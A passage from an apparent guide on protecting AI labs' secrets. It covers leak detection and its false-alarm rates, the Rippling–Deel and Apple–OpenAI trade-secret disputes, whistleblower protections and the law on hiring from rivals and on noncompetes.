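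Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would reduce labs' productivity too much. This view carries some weight because Thiergart advocates very strong security. Thiergart would have labs adapt government methods where they can and invent new ones where they can't.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that leaking all five techniques would shorten the lab's lead by six months, and leaking one would shorten it by a fifth of that. The lab would lose an average of 1.1 months of its lead a year to deliberate leaks if everyone knew everything, and about 0.3 months if compartments limited the full set to 10 people. Compartments would therefore save 0.8 months a year, so they are worthwhile only if they slow research by less than about 7%.

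If the leak rate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the slowdown has to be under 1%, which would be hard to achieve. Nobody has measured the leak rate or the slowdown at an AI lab. The case for compartments would be stronger if people leak by accident, and weaker if rivals can discover the techniques on their own.

Given this uncertainty, a lab could reasonably adopt need-to-know sharing everywhere and reserve formal compartments for the few techniques that would take a competitor many months to find. Within a year, it could estimate how much the compartments slow work by comparing how long similar projects take inside and outside them.

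## Detecting and investigating a suspected leak

Compartments limit what one person can leak, but they don't show whether anyone has leaked. The first hint may come from security software, a worried colleague or a competitor's product that looks oddly similar to the lab's own work. Any of these can be wrong, and an accusation of leaking can end a career, so a lab needs to judge how reliable a hint is before acting on it.

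### What each method can detect

| Method | How it works | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-loss prevention | Software checks outgoing emails, uploads and copies against rules or digital fingerprints of sensitive files | A restricted document on its way to a personal account | Anything spoken or remembered; secrets the lab never listed |
| Behavior monitoring | Software compares a person's activity with their own past or with their colleagues' activity | Someone suddenly opening hundreds of files from other projects | People who leak what they use every day |
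| Access logs | Systems record who opened what, and when | Who had opened a file by a given date | What anyone did with it afterward |
| Coworker reports | Staff describe conduct that worries them | Boasting, odd questions, a photographed screen | Private conversations; some reports reflect a grudge |
| Canary trap | The lab puts marked or false information where only a few people can find it | Which copy or group a leak came from | Leaks of anything unmarked; ideas retold in other words |

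In the thefts of intellectual property that CERT analyzed, 79% of the insiders took material from their own area of work. Many presumably had a routine reason to open it, which makes this kind of theft hard to detect by monitoring behavior. Access logs are most useful after a leak. If a secret got out in March, a list of the 40 people who had opened the file by then gives investigators somewhere to start, though it leaves out anyone who heard about it in a meeting.

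A canary trap gives each reader a differently worded copy of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced. If a memo has six places where either of two wordings would do, there are 64 possible versions, enough for each of 40 readers to receive a unique one. If a copy turns up at a competitor, the lab knows whose copy it was, but a housemate could have photographed it or a hacker could have taken it. Planting false information also carries a risk, because honest staff may act on it, for example by working all weekend to meet a fake launch date.

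None of the five methods would normally detect a conversation at home. File and network monitoring would also miss a hidden recorder like the one an OpenAI engineer is accused of planting. A judge has set the trial in that case for January 20 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

Ordinary work records sometimes contain more evidence than any detector would find. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* describes a suit by Dorsia, a hospitality platform, against a former senior engineer. Dorsia alleges that the engineer used a company-paid Claude account to plan a move to a rival and ignored the chatbot's warnings about taking confidential information along. Such records can help once a lab has grounds to suspect someone, but reading every employee's chats to look for such a plan would be far more intrusive.

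### What an alert is worth

When nearly everyone who takes a test is innocent, even a fairly accurate test can fail far more innocent people than guilty ones. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. The Council assumed a lie detector more accurate than the research supported. When examiners set it to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent employees (16%) also fail, so only about 0.5% of the 1,606 people who fail are spies. If examiners change the threshold so that only 39 innocent employees fail, 8 of the 10 spies pass.

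Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, 5 of whom are leaking secrets, and uses a test with the same error rates. The test catches 80% of the 5 leakers, which is 4. It also flags 16% of the 2,995 innocent people, which is 479. Of the 483 people flagged, 4 are guilty.

| Group and threshold | Guilty, caught | Guilty, missed | Innocent, flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
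| 10,000 employees, 10 spies, sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies, strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |
| 3,000 lab staff, 5 leakers, sensitive | 4 | 1 | 479 | 0.8% |
| 3,000 lab staff, 5 leakers, strict | 1 | 4 | 12 | 7.7% |

At 10 hours each, investigating all 483 people would take 4,830 hours, more than two years' work for one investigator.

A flagged person's tie to a competitor is weaker evidence of leaking than one might expect. In the earlier invented example, 6 of 2,000 people with close ties leaked in a year. The sensitive test would catch about 5 of them and wrongly flag 319 of the other 1,994, so a flagged person with a close tie would have only about a 1.5% chance of being a leaker.

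A second check can narrow the group. Suppose investigators review access records for the 483 people and find something unexplained for 3 of the 4 leakers and for 2% of the innocent, or about 10 people. That leaves about 13 people, 3 of them guilty. This would justify a careful conversation with each of them, but most would have done nothing wrong. The second check has to be independent of the first. If both flag people who work at night, the second adds very little.

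An alert can therefore justify a closer look at the records behind it and help investigators decide where to begin, but not dismissing people, passing them over for promotion or telling their managers they are under suspicion. The National Research Council similarly advised treating a failed polygraph test only as a reason for detailed follow-up, never as grounds for action against an employee. Passing doesn't prove innocence either, since 4 of the lab's 5 leakers pass at the strict threshold.

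The Council found that polygraphs do better than chance when the questions concern a specific incident, but that this evidence doesn't support using them to screen whole workforces. An honest person can give a clear answer to "Did you take the file home yesterday?" but may not know how to answer a question about ever having revealed confidential information, especially in a field where people talk about their work constantly. Private labs could seldom use a polygraph, because federal law forbids most employers to screen staff with one and California law forbids employers to require one.

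### Tests of insider-threat software

Researchers rarely have records of real leaks to test detection software on, so many use the simulated CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which is separate from CERT's collection of court cases. Version r4.2 contains the logins, emails, web visits, file activity and device use of about 1,000 fictional employees over 17 months, with 70 insider cases among them.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports that, on this dataset, waiting for several kinds of evidence before raising an alert cut false alarms from 79.72 a day to 6.32. At the lower rate, a lab of 3,000 would get about 19 false alarms a day, which would take nine and a half hours to review at half an hour each. Another version of the system produced 0.42 false alarms a day but detected almost no insiders. The paper mistakenly describes the CERT records as real company data, so the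 result is weaker evidence about real workplaces than it appears.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested detectors on both simulated and real records. On the simulated CERT dataset, combining several signals found half as many insider cases as simpler methods but raised one-fiftieth as many false alarms. On real login records, which included 169 attack cases staged by testers, the ordinary versions found none, even when the researchers allowed 100 false alarms a day. Only a version with an added neural network found any within that limit. It raised one correct alert, which covered 19 of the cases, and 7.5 false alarms a day.

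The comparison puts the detectors at a slight disadvantage because they work by connecting evidence from several systems, and the real records came from only one. Testers who imitate attackers may also behave differently from disloyal staff. But a lab that bought such a detector because of its CERT score could easily be disappointed.

*OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a newer simulated dataset, notes that CERT's simulated employees vary little in their behavior and that their records lack the chat threads, task tickets and notes on code changes that a modern company produces. AI researchers are also unusual employees, since in an ordinary week one might start a job at 3 a.m., open another team's code for the first time and move several terabytes of data.

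A detector may also learn quirks of the simulated data instead of signs of theft. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write artificial system logs in which 1% of the messages showed signs of an insider threat. Sonnet then detected those messages better than GPT-4o on nearly every measure, but it was being tested on logs it had written.

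Accuracy also drops on harder data in the related field of detecting hackers. *HIDBench* (2026) reports that, on average, 85% of the alerts from Velox, an existing detector, were correct on one family of datasets, but only 12% were correct on a more complex one. A lab should therefore test a detector on its own records before relying on it, and take no action against anyone based on alerts during the test.

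### The trap Rippling set for Deel

Rippling and Deel sell competing payroll and human resources software. In March 2025 Rippling sued Deel in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that Deel had paid Keith O'Brien, a Rippling employee in Dublin, to spy on his employer. Deel denies this.

Rippling became suspicious because of its records. According to the complaint, quoted in The Quota's *Tech HR company Rippling alleges competitor Deel sent mole*, O'Brien worked in payroll operations, but began previewing channels in Slack, the company's chat system, far more often in November 2024 than before. Rippling counted more than 450 views of channels about competing with Deel. Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy* (2025) adds that O'Brien searched for the word "Deel" an average of 23 times a day over four months.

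Behavior monitoring is well suited to a case like this, in which one person's activity changed suddenly and involved material unrelated to their job. But the searches could not show where the information went, and an employee hoping to move into sales might also have read those channels.

Rippling then sent a letter to Deel's chairman, its head of US legal and an outside lawyer. The letter mentioned a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and, according to HR Dive, suggested that people were sharing embarrassing information there. The channel existed, but nobody had ever used it. Rippling says O'Brien searched for it for the first time within hours of the letter.

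Canary traps usually track information leaving a company, but this one tested whether a channel name sent outside Rippling would prompt a search inside it. Anyone was unlikely to search for that name by chance, so the search is much stronger evidence than the earlier activity. On its own, it supports only the conclusion that the name reached O'Brien, most likely from one of the recipients or someone they told. That is narrower than Rippling's conclusion that Deel's top executives or lawyers were running a spy. The search doesn't identify who passed on the name or show what O'Brien had sent to Deel before. Rippling also had to rule out a tip from one of its own staff who knew about the trap.

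Rippling obtained an Irish court order to preserve O'Brien's phone. Rippling says that when solicitors served the order at the Dublin office, O'Brien locked himself in a bathroom and then fled the building.

*The alleged Deel spy just admitted to passing along company secrets* (Morse, 2025) describes a sworn statement that O'Brien later gave to an Irish court. O'Brien said that Deel's chief executive had mentioned James Bond and offered him money to stay at Rippling and spy. He said he received $6,000 in November 2024 and monthly payments afterward. He also said that Deel's legal team had asked him to destroy his old phone with an axe.

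Deel admits to a single $6,000 payment but says it covered O'Brien's living expenses while he prepared to leave Rippling. Calcalist's *Fresh court documents show Deel admitted $6K payment, rejecting Rippling spy allegations* reports that Deel also attacks O'Brien's credibility, because his cooperation agreements with Rippling included financial incentives and protection from legal costs. That is a fair reason to look for other evidence. The admitted payment and the search for the empty channel support parts of O'Brien's account but don't establish what the money was for.

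Bloomberg Government's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026) reports that Judge Charles Breyer allowed the racketeering and trade secret claims to proceed in February 2026. At that stage, a judge considers whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. The quotations Rippling selected from the ruling for *Federal Court Rejects Deel's Ploy to Evade American Justice* can give the impression that the judge had already found the allegations true.

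*Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026) reports that Breyer rejected Deel's request to block O'Brien's testimony on September 25, 2026. O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 of Deel's questions and requests, partly by citing his right not to incriminate himself. Breyer sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration but let Deel pursue some false advertising claims. The Currency's *US Justice Department opens criminal probe into Silicon Valley spy allegations* cites a Wall Street Journal report that prosecutors have issued grand jury subpoenas. Calcalist reports that Deel said it was not aware of a criminal investigation. No court has yet decided whether Deel spied on Rippling.

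An AI lab would struggle to use the same trap on a couple, because a partner at a rival can ask about a strange code name at home, leaving no search record. Rippling also had months of unusual activity by one person before it set the trap. Planting bait for everyone with a partner at a competitor would treat all of them as suspects and would probably stop people from voluntarily reporting such relationships.

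### Running an investigation

Suppose Lab B announces a method for cleaning training data, and Lab A has been secretly using the same method for four months. A researcher at Lab A is married to someone on Lab B's data team, and an executive at Lab A is sure that the marriage explains how Lab B got the method.

Lab A should first preserve its records. Many systems automatically delete logs and messages after a few weeks or months, so someone has to turn off deletion for the relevant files and note who handles the copies. Investigators should search only the lab's own systems and follow its written privacy policy. In California, they generally can't record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it.

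They should then write down exactly which details of the method appear to have leaked, when Lab A first had each one, and the earliest sign that Lab B had it. This often reveals an innocent explanation. Both labs may have built on the same paper, a Lab A engineer may have described the idea at a conference, or a supplier may have worked for both. Lab B may also have come up with the method independently.

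The possibility of independent discovery can make a leak an unlikely explanation for Lab B's announcement. Suppose there was a 1% chance that anyone had leaked the method to Lab B. With a leak, Lab B had a 50% chance of announcing the method by now, compared with a 30% chance of finding and announcing it without one. In 10,000 such situations, the 100 leaks would lead to 50 announcements, and the 9,900 cases without a leak would lead to 2,970. Given the announcement, the chance that someone leaked the method is therefore 50 in 3,020, or 1.7%.

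Suppose that Lab B's version includes three odd settings, one of which Lab A had chosen by mistake. If the chance of Lab B choosing all three independently is 1 in 1,000, only about 10 such announcements would occur without a leak, and the probability of a leak rises to 83%. Shared mistakes are much better evidence of a leak than a shared good idea. But the 83% covers a leak by anyone, including a former employee, and the researcher's marriage doesn't show who was responsible.

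Few people should know about the investigation. A lawyer, an investigator and someone from human resources may be enough, and the lab should check that none of them has a tie to the people involved. The researcher's manager usually doesn't need to know. If Lab A has good reason to think a leak is continuing, it can pause access to the affected project for a few days and explain that the pause isn't a finding of guilt.

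The lab should tell the researcher the specific concern before deciding anything, and allow them time to point to records that investigators missed. The lab's lawyer should explain that they represent the company and not the researcher, who may want separate advice. Nobody should ask what the spouse's team is working on, because a truthful answer could reveal Lab B's secrets to Lab A.

Someone who didn't run the investigation should make the decision. If the evidence doesn't support the suspicion, Lab A should tell the researcher so in writing and restore any access it paused. If the evidence does support the suspicion, the lab may still be far from proving theft in court.

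### Leaks, whistleblowing and safety exchanges

Investigators also have to ask whether the law or the lab itself allowed the disclosure.

| | Leak to a rival | Protected whistleblowing | Permitted safety exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A competitor, or someone acting for one | A government authority, or someone inside the lab who can act on the problem | Named staff at other labs |
| Usual content | Techniques, weights or plans | Evidence of danger or of a broken law | Threats, weaknesses and dangerous abilities of models |
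| Permission | None | The law gives it, whatever the lab prefers | The lab gives it, usually in writing |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers at companies that train the largest AI models if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about its violations of the act or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report.

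Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The act doesn't list competitors or journalists among those to whom employees can make protected disclosures. It also doesn't cover many researchers and engineers, although an older California law protects employees generally when they tell a government agency or a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

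The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. As introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also protect people who report security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers to the public, even if the company broke no law.

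A person accused of leaking may also claim to be a whistleblower. Axios' *Deel replies to Rippling's espionage allegations* (2025) reports that O'Brien had told Irish authorities about alleged sanctions violations by Rippling. According to Claims Journal (2025), O'Brien said in a sworn statement that he made up whistleblower concerns at Deel's request. Deel says the statement is full of falsehoods and that O'Brien made it under extreme duress.

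Judging each disclosure separately helps investigators distinguish whistleblowing from leaking. A sincere report to a regulator can be protected even if the same person sold customer lists to a rival, but the report doesn't excuse the sale. Before a leak investigation begins, a lawyer outside the suspect's chain of command should check whether the suspect recently raised a safety concern, and whether the lab would investigate the same conduct by someone who hadn't. The lab should not use the investigation to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

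#### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to a report by The Information that The Decoder cited. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

Aschenbrenner later gave his account on a podcast. The blogger thezvi summarized it in *OpenAI #8*, cautioning that it was only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI needed to better protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He said he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so.

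The main reason OpenAI gave for firing him, he said, was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, which he considered already public. It also said he was unforthcoming during the investigation because he couldn't remember whom he had sent the document to. He said OpenAI told him the security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning.

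An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. Neither The Decoder's article nor his own account describes any secret reaching a competing lab.

The two disclosures raise different questions. Sending a document to outside researchers could break a confidentiality rule, depending on what was in it and what OpenAI normally allowed. Aschenbrenner said such sharing was normal, and an investigator could have tested that by checking how OpenAI treated others who did the same. Giving directors a memo about weak security is much closer to whistleblowing. SB 53 didn't exist yet, and it's unclear whether it would have covered his job or the memo. If it had, and he had shown that the memo contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. There isn't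 enough public information to tell which side is right.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, reproduced by thezvi, asking labs for stronger whistleblower protection. They wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization, and argued that staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public until their lab provided one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that disclosing confidential information could itself be dangerous, and that the letter's proposal would let safety staff decide what to reveal. SB 53 partly meets both concerns by protecting reports to authorities but not publication.

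#### What competing labs may tell each other

Labs also exchange some safety information on purpose. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced an agreement to share information about threats, model weaknesses and worrying capabilities. A participating lab should tell its staff in writing which subjects they may discuss and with whom. If a researcher bypasses the approved contact and warns a friend at a rival lab about a new way to defeat the safeguards on both labs' models, a reminder of the rules is probably a better response than a leak investigation.

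Antitrust law limits what else labs can share or agree to. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging prices, launch dates or pay data can help prove such an agreement or be unlawful in itself. In Todd v. Exxon (2001), a federal appeals court allowed a case to proceed against oil companies that had exchanged detailed salary data. Safety warnings rarely need to include such information. A joint promise to delay new models for testing is harder to judge because it might protect the public but also reduce competition. Antitrust law has no general exemption for safety agreements.

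Two labs that worry about leaks through job changes can't simply agree not to recruit each other's staff. In 2010, Apple, Google and four other technology companies settled a Justice Department antitrust case over agreements not to cold-call each other's employees.

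## Hiring from a rival and handling departures

Competing labs can't agree not to recruit each other's staff, so each lab needs its own way of handling people who move between them. The risk starts during job discussions, which may have lasted several weeks in Barret Zoph's case. It continues after the move because former colleagues stay in touch and old files may still be on a personal laptop.

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI gives an unusually detailed public account of such a period, although the companies agree on very little of it. The suit is about consumer devices, but an AI lab's interviewers could get a training method out of a candidate in much the same way.

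### Apple v. OpenAI

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. The suit makes four trade secret claims and two breach of contract claims, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). Tan spent 24 years at Apple, where he helped run product design for the iPhone, and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Liu, an electrical engineer, moved to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations.

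#### What Apple alleges

Forlini's *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (2026) summarizes the complaint. Apple alleges that Tan used its internal code names in job interviews to get candidates to reveal more, and asked them to bring design files and prototypes. One candidate allegedly answered that he "didn't even know we could take those from the office." Code names can work well in interviews because a candidate who hears one may assume the interviewer already knows about the project.

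Apple also alleges that Tan told recruits to hide where they were going and stay at Apple as long as they could. According to Deutscher's *Apple sues OpenAI, former employees over alleged intellectual property theft* (2026), Apple says he gave them information from a confidential document about its security procedures.

Apple's allegations against Liu are about what happened after he left. It says he kept a work laptop, ignored requests for an exit interview and used a login flaw to download dozens of confidential files. It also says a former colleague still at Apple kept passing him secrets, and that he told her which confidential material to study before her OpenAI interview. OpenAI hired her about four months after Liu, and Apple has not sued her. If she did pass him secrets, she could have given OpenAI newer information than Liu remembered.

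On August 3, Apple said it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. "Kept or used" covers very different conduct, from building a product with a stolen design to forgetting to delete a folder from an online account.

#### What OpenAI denies

OpenAI says that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets, that Tan always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information, and that the interviews were ordinary. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) includes messages showing that Apple employees kept asking Liu for help after his last day, January 22. One was still signed in to Liu's personal iCloud account in late January to copy work files. Others asked technical questions into March, and Liu answered them, until one Apple employee called the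 exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread.

These messages support OpenAI's claim that Apple handled the departure badly, but they do not explain the dozens of files that Apple says Liu downloaded or the advice he allegedly gave his former colleague.

The companies also disagree about Apple's attempt to warn OpenAI. Apple said it wrote to OpenAI in February and got no answer. The emails OpenAI published show that Apple's outside lawyer wrote to OpenAI's general counsel about former employees keeping confidential information. Minutes later, the lawyer sent the general counsel a message meant for someone else, with thanks for a phone call the two had never had. The general counsel complained to Apple, the lawyer apologized, and the correspondence ended. OpenAI says Apple raised none of the lawsuit's specific claims then. Either company could have followed up during the next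 five months.

#### What the judge has ordered

Judge Edward Davila has made several rulings about evidence but has not decided whether anyone took a trade secret. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that on October 13 he ordered the defendants to hand over the guides, checklists and scripts they used to interview Apple candidates for hardware jobs, and allowed Apple to question Tan, Liu and the former colleague under oath. He refused to speed up Apple's demand for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He called the defendants' complaint that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous."

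The next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction stopping former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He did not have to grant one, because the parties reached an agreement, which he approved on October 16. Under the agreement, described in The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), the defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, to preserve evidence, and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that hold Apple material. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI had accepted the first two conditions in the summer, but not an inspection.

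Apple has since said that the court "ordered" OpenAI to stop using its information. That overstates the order, which makes a promise binding and contains no finding that OpenAI had used the information. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) gives the trial date as July 19, 2027.

#### OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI sued Apple in return on November 27. It alleges that an employee left Apple, spent six months at OpenAI, and then returned to Apple with confidential information about a new device and OpenAI's hardware roadmap. OpenAI said in October that the employee had sent more than 100 files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it found no evidence of this and denies using the employee to get OpenAI's information. OpenAI also accuses Apple of threatening suppliers that work for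 both companies, and Apple denies trying to suppress competition.

In its broadest counterclaim, OpenAI alleges that Apple encourages staff to work on their personal Apple devices and accounts, prevents an orderly separation when they resign, and continues to access the accounts afterward, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI argues that Apple could then accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft, a phrase that CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* quotes from the filing. Apple replies that its case is about deliberate theft, not files kept by accident.

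Liu's messages give the counterclaim some support, since his work files were in a personal account. But they show a disorderly exit rather than a plan to catch people, and a company can be careless about departures and still be the victim of a theft. OpenAI's own accusation also involves files in personal accounts, so OpenAI will probably need to distinguish files that someone sent out deliberately from files left there because of an employer's usual practices.

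### What the hiring lab should do

Interviewers should ask about problems the lab has made up or work the candidate has published, so that they can test the candidate's ability without asking them to reveal anything confidential.

| Risky question | Safer question |
|---|---|
| How did your team clean its training data? | Here is a messy sample. How would you clean it? |
| Why did your lab give up on that approach? | When would you expect this approach to fail, judging by published results? |
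| How many chips did your last project use? | How would you divide 1,000 chips between these two experiments? |
| What is it like to work on this project? (using its code name) | Which of your published papers would you do differently now? |

A candidate may still reveal a secret when answering a safe question, because the best method they know is the one they use at work. Interviewers should say at the start that "I can't discuss that" will not count against anyone, and change the subject if a candidate starts to reveal confidential information. The lab should keep its interview scripts, because Davila's order shows that a court may ask for them, and a careful script will help an honest lab defend itself.

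The hiring lab should warn candidates in writing not to bring or send anything from their current employer, not to open files they don't need for their current job, and to return everything before they leave. It should give this warning before the first technical interview and again with the offer. Candidates don't have to tell their employer where they are going, but the lab should never coach them to lie about it or to stay longer to keep their access. Hiring managers need the same instructions, because the warning does little good if they contradict it on the phone.

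Before a recruit's first day, the lab should have them check the places where old work might remain: laptops, phones, drives, cloud storage, email, code repositories, chat apps and conversations with AI assistants. California law generally bars employers from demanding access to personal online accounts, so the recruit has to do most of this alone or with a lawyer. Recruits who find old files should not delete them, because that could look like destroying evidence. An outside lawyer can hold the files and arrange their return.

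Nobody at the new lab should open the files either. *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans*, a note from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, points out that under federal law, acquiring a secret by improper means can be misappropriation even if nobody uses it.

For the first few months, the recruit should work on something that doesn't overlap with their old project. A researcher who designed data filters at Lab A could spend that time at Lab B testing finished models. Lab B gives up some of what it hired the person for, so the restriction should end when their knowledge of the old project has lost most of its value. Lab B can also save a dated copy of its own notes on the overlapping project the day before the recruit arrives. If Lab A later claims that its filter is in Lab B's product, Lab B can show what it had before the hire.

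### What the losing lab should do

Theft can begin well before an employee leaves, as it did in some of CERT's cases, so the lab should regularly remove access people no longer need rather than try to guess who is about to quit. Once someone resigns, the lab should reduce their access to what the handover requires, save the relevant logs and check them for unusual transfers. A manager should explain that these steps apply to everyone who resigns. If the lab marches people out of the building when they resign, others will wait until their last day to say they are leaving.

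The exit interview should produce a list of what the departing employee has, where it is and who will take over their work. The interviewer can ask where the employee is going but can't insist on an answer. The interviewer should also ask about personal accounts and devices, which are now at issue in a dispute between Apple and OpenAI. This discussion will be much shorter if the lab never let anyone keep work in a personal account.

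A departing employee should return the lab's material within hours. The messages OpenAI published describe a colleague of Liu's trying to move his files with a 64-gigabyte drive and a wireless transfer that failed, then finishing the job from his iCloud account. The lab should move the files to its own storage while the person still works there, collect every device on its inventory, and confirm that the old account no longer works by trying to log in.

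A written reminder of a departing employee's duties should name the subjects the lab considers secret, such as "the data mixture for our current model," without describing them. A phrase like "everything you learned here" is too broad to guide anyone and would cover the employee's own skills. The reminder should include someone to call with questions and state that the employee may still report wrongdoing to the authorities.

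The lab also has to instruct the people who stay. They can have dinner with a former colleague, but questions about the colleague's old job should go through a manager. An Apple employee who asked Liu how a component worked was telling someone at a competitor which component Apple's team was working on.

### Contracts that slow people down

#### Noncompete clauses

California voids noncompetes under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, which applies, with narrow exceptions, to any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. In Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008), the state's supreme court declined to add an exception for partial restraints. Since 2024, California has also treated noncompetes as void wherever the employee signed them, and employees can sue a company that tries to enforce one. The main exception covers people who sell a business,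 so a lab that buys a start-up can usually bind the owners who sell it but not the engineers it hires along with them.

Noncompete rules vary in other states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most noncompetes nationally in 2024, but a federal court in Texas blocked the rule before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

#### Paid notice periods

British courts can enforce a noncompete that goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Many British employers also use garden leave, in which someone who has resigned stays on the payroll for a notice period but does no work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had paid noncompetes lasting six months, or a year for some senior researchers. Google said it used noncompetes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research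 director then at Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind employees were contacting him "in despair" to ask how to escape their noncompetes.

Suppose a departing researcher knows a method that competitors would discover on their own in nine months. If the researcher starts at a rival the next day, the rival could gain a nine-month head start. Six months of paid leave before the move would reduce that to three months. If the researcher earns $1 million a year, the lab pays $500,000 for the delay, and doing the same for 40 people a year costs $20 million. Most of them would never have revealed anything, so the lab would do better to reserve long leave for the few who know its most valuable methods. Leave also can't prevent a researcher from phoning the next employer and describing the method before starting work there.

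A California lab could offer similar pay to people who choose to wait, but it would have trouble forcing anyone to wait. Most employees there can quit at any time, and a compulsory notice period meant to keep someone from joining a competitor may be void under section 16600.

#### Non-solicitation terms

A non-solicitation term lets people take a new job but bars them from recruiting former colleagues or pursuing former clients. It would help against the group departures common in AI, but California employers can't rely on it. The court in Edwards struck down a restriction on soliciting clients, and in AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare (2018) a state appeals court voided a promise by recruiters not to recruit former coworkers.

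Someone who is still employed has less freedom to recruit colleagues for a rival. In Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen (1966), California's supreme court held that a publishing company's president had breached his duties by secretly helping a competitor hire the company's staff before he left. An AI lab's research chief who spends their last month there recruiting their team for a rival could face the same claim, even though anyone on the team is free to leave.

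### What free movement gains and costs

Supporters of free movement between employers argue that people carry ideas to places that can use them, and that new companies need experienced staff. Critics argue that a company will spend less on research and training if its competitors can get the results by hiring its employees.

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested part of the first argument with monthly US survey data on college-educated men. In the computer industry, the monthly rate of changing employers was 0.8 percentage points higher in Silicon Valley than in other states, a difference of about 40% of the sample's average rate. Rates were similarly high in California's other computer clusters, which fits the idea that state law matters. But Californians outside the computer industry changed employers no more often than anyone else, so the law can't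 be the whole explanation.

Michigan provides a cleaner test. In 1985 its legislature repealed a ban on noncompetes, apparently by accident, while rewriting its antitrust law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to follow inventors in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, compared with inventors in states that kept their bans. The drop was larger for specialists who, like many AI researchers, have narrow skills and would most likely take their next job with a direct competitor.

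Neither study measures innovation itself, but Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei did so in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023) by comparing patenting before and after states changed their laws. An average-sized move toward stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the next ten years. Publicly traded companies invested more when noncompetes were easier to enforce, which gives some support to the other side, but they still produced less innovation.

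Companies may train employees less when employees can leave easily. In *Consider This* (2019), Starr compared occupations that use noncompetes heavily with those that rarely do, across states with different laws. Going from no enforcement of noncompetes to average enforcement was associated with 14% more training but 4% lower hourly wages. Most of this training has little in common with AI research, and other differences between states could explain some of the gap.

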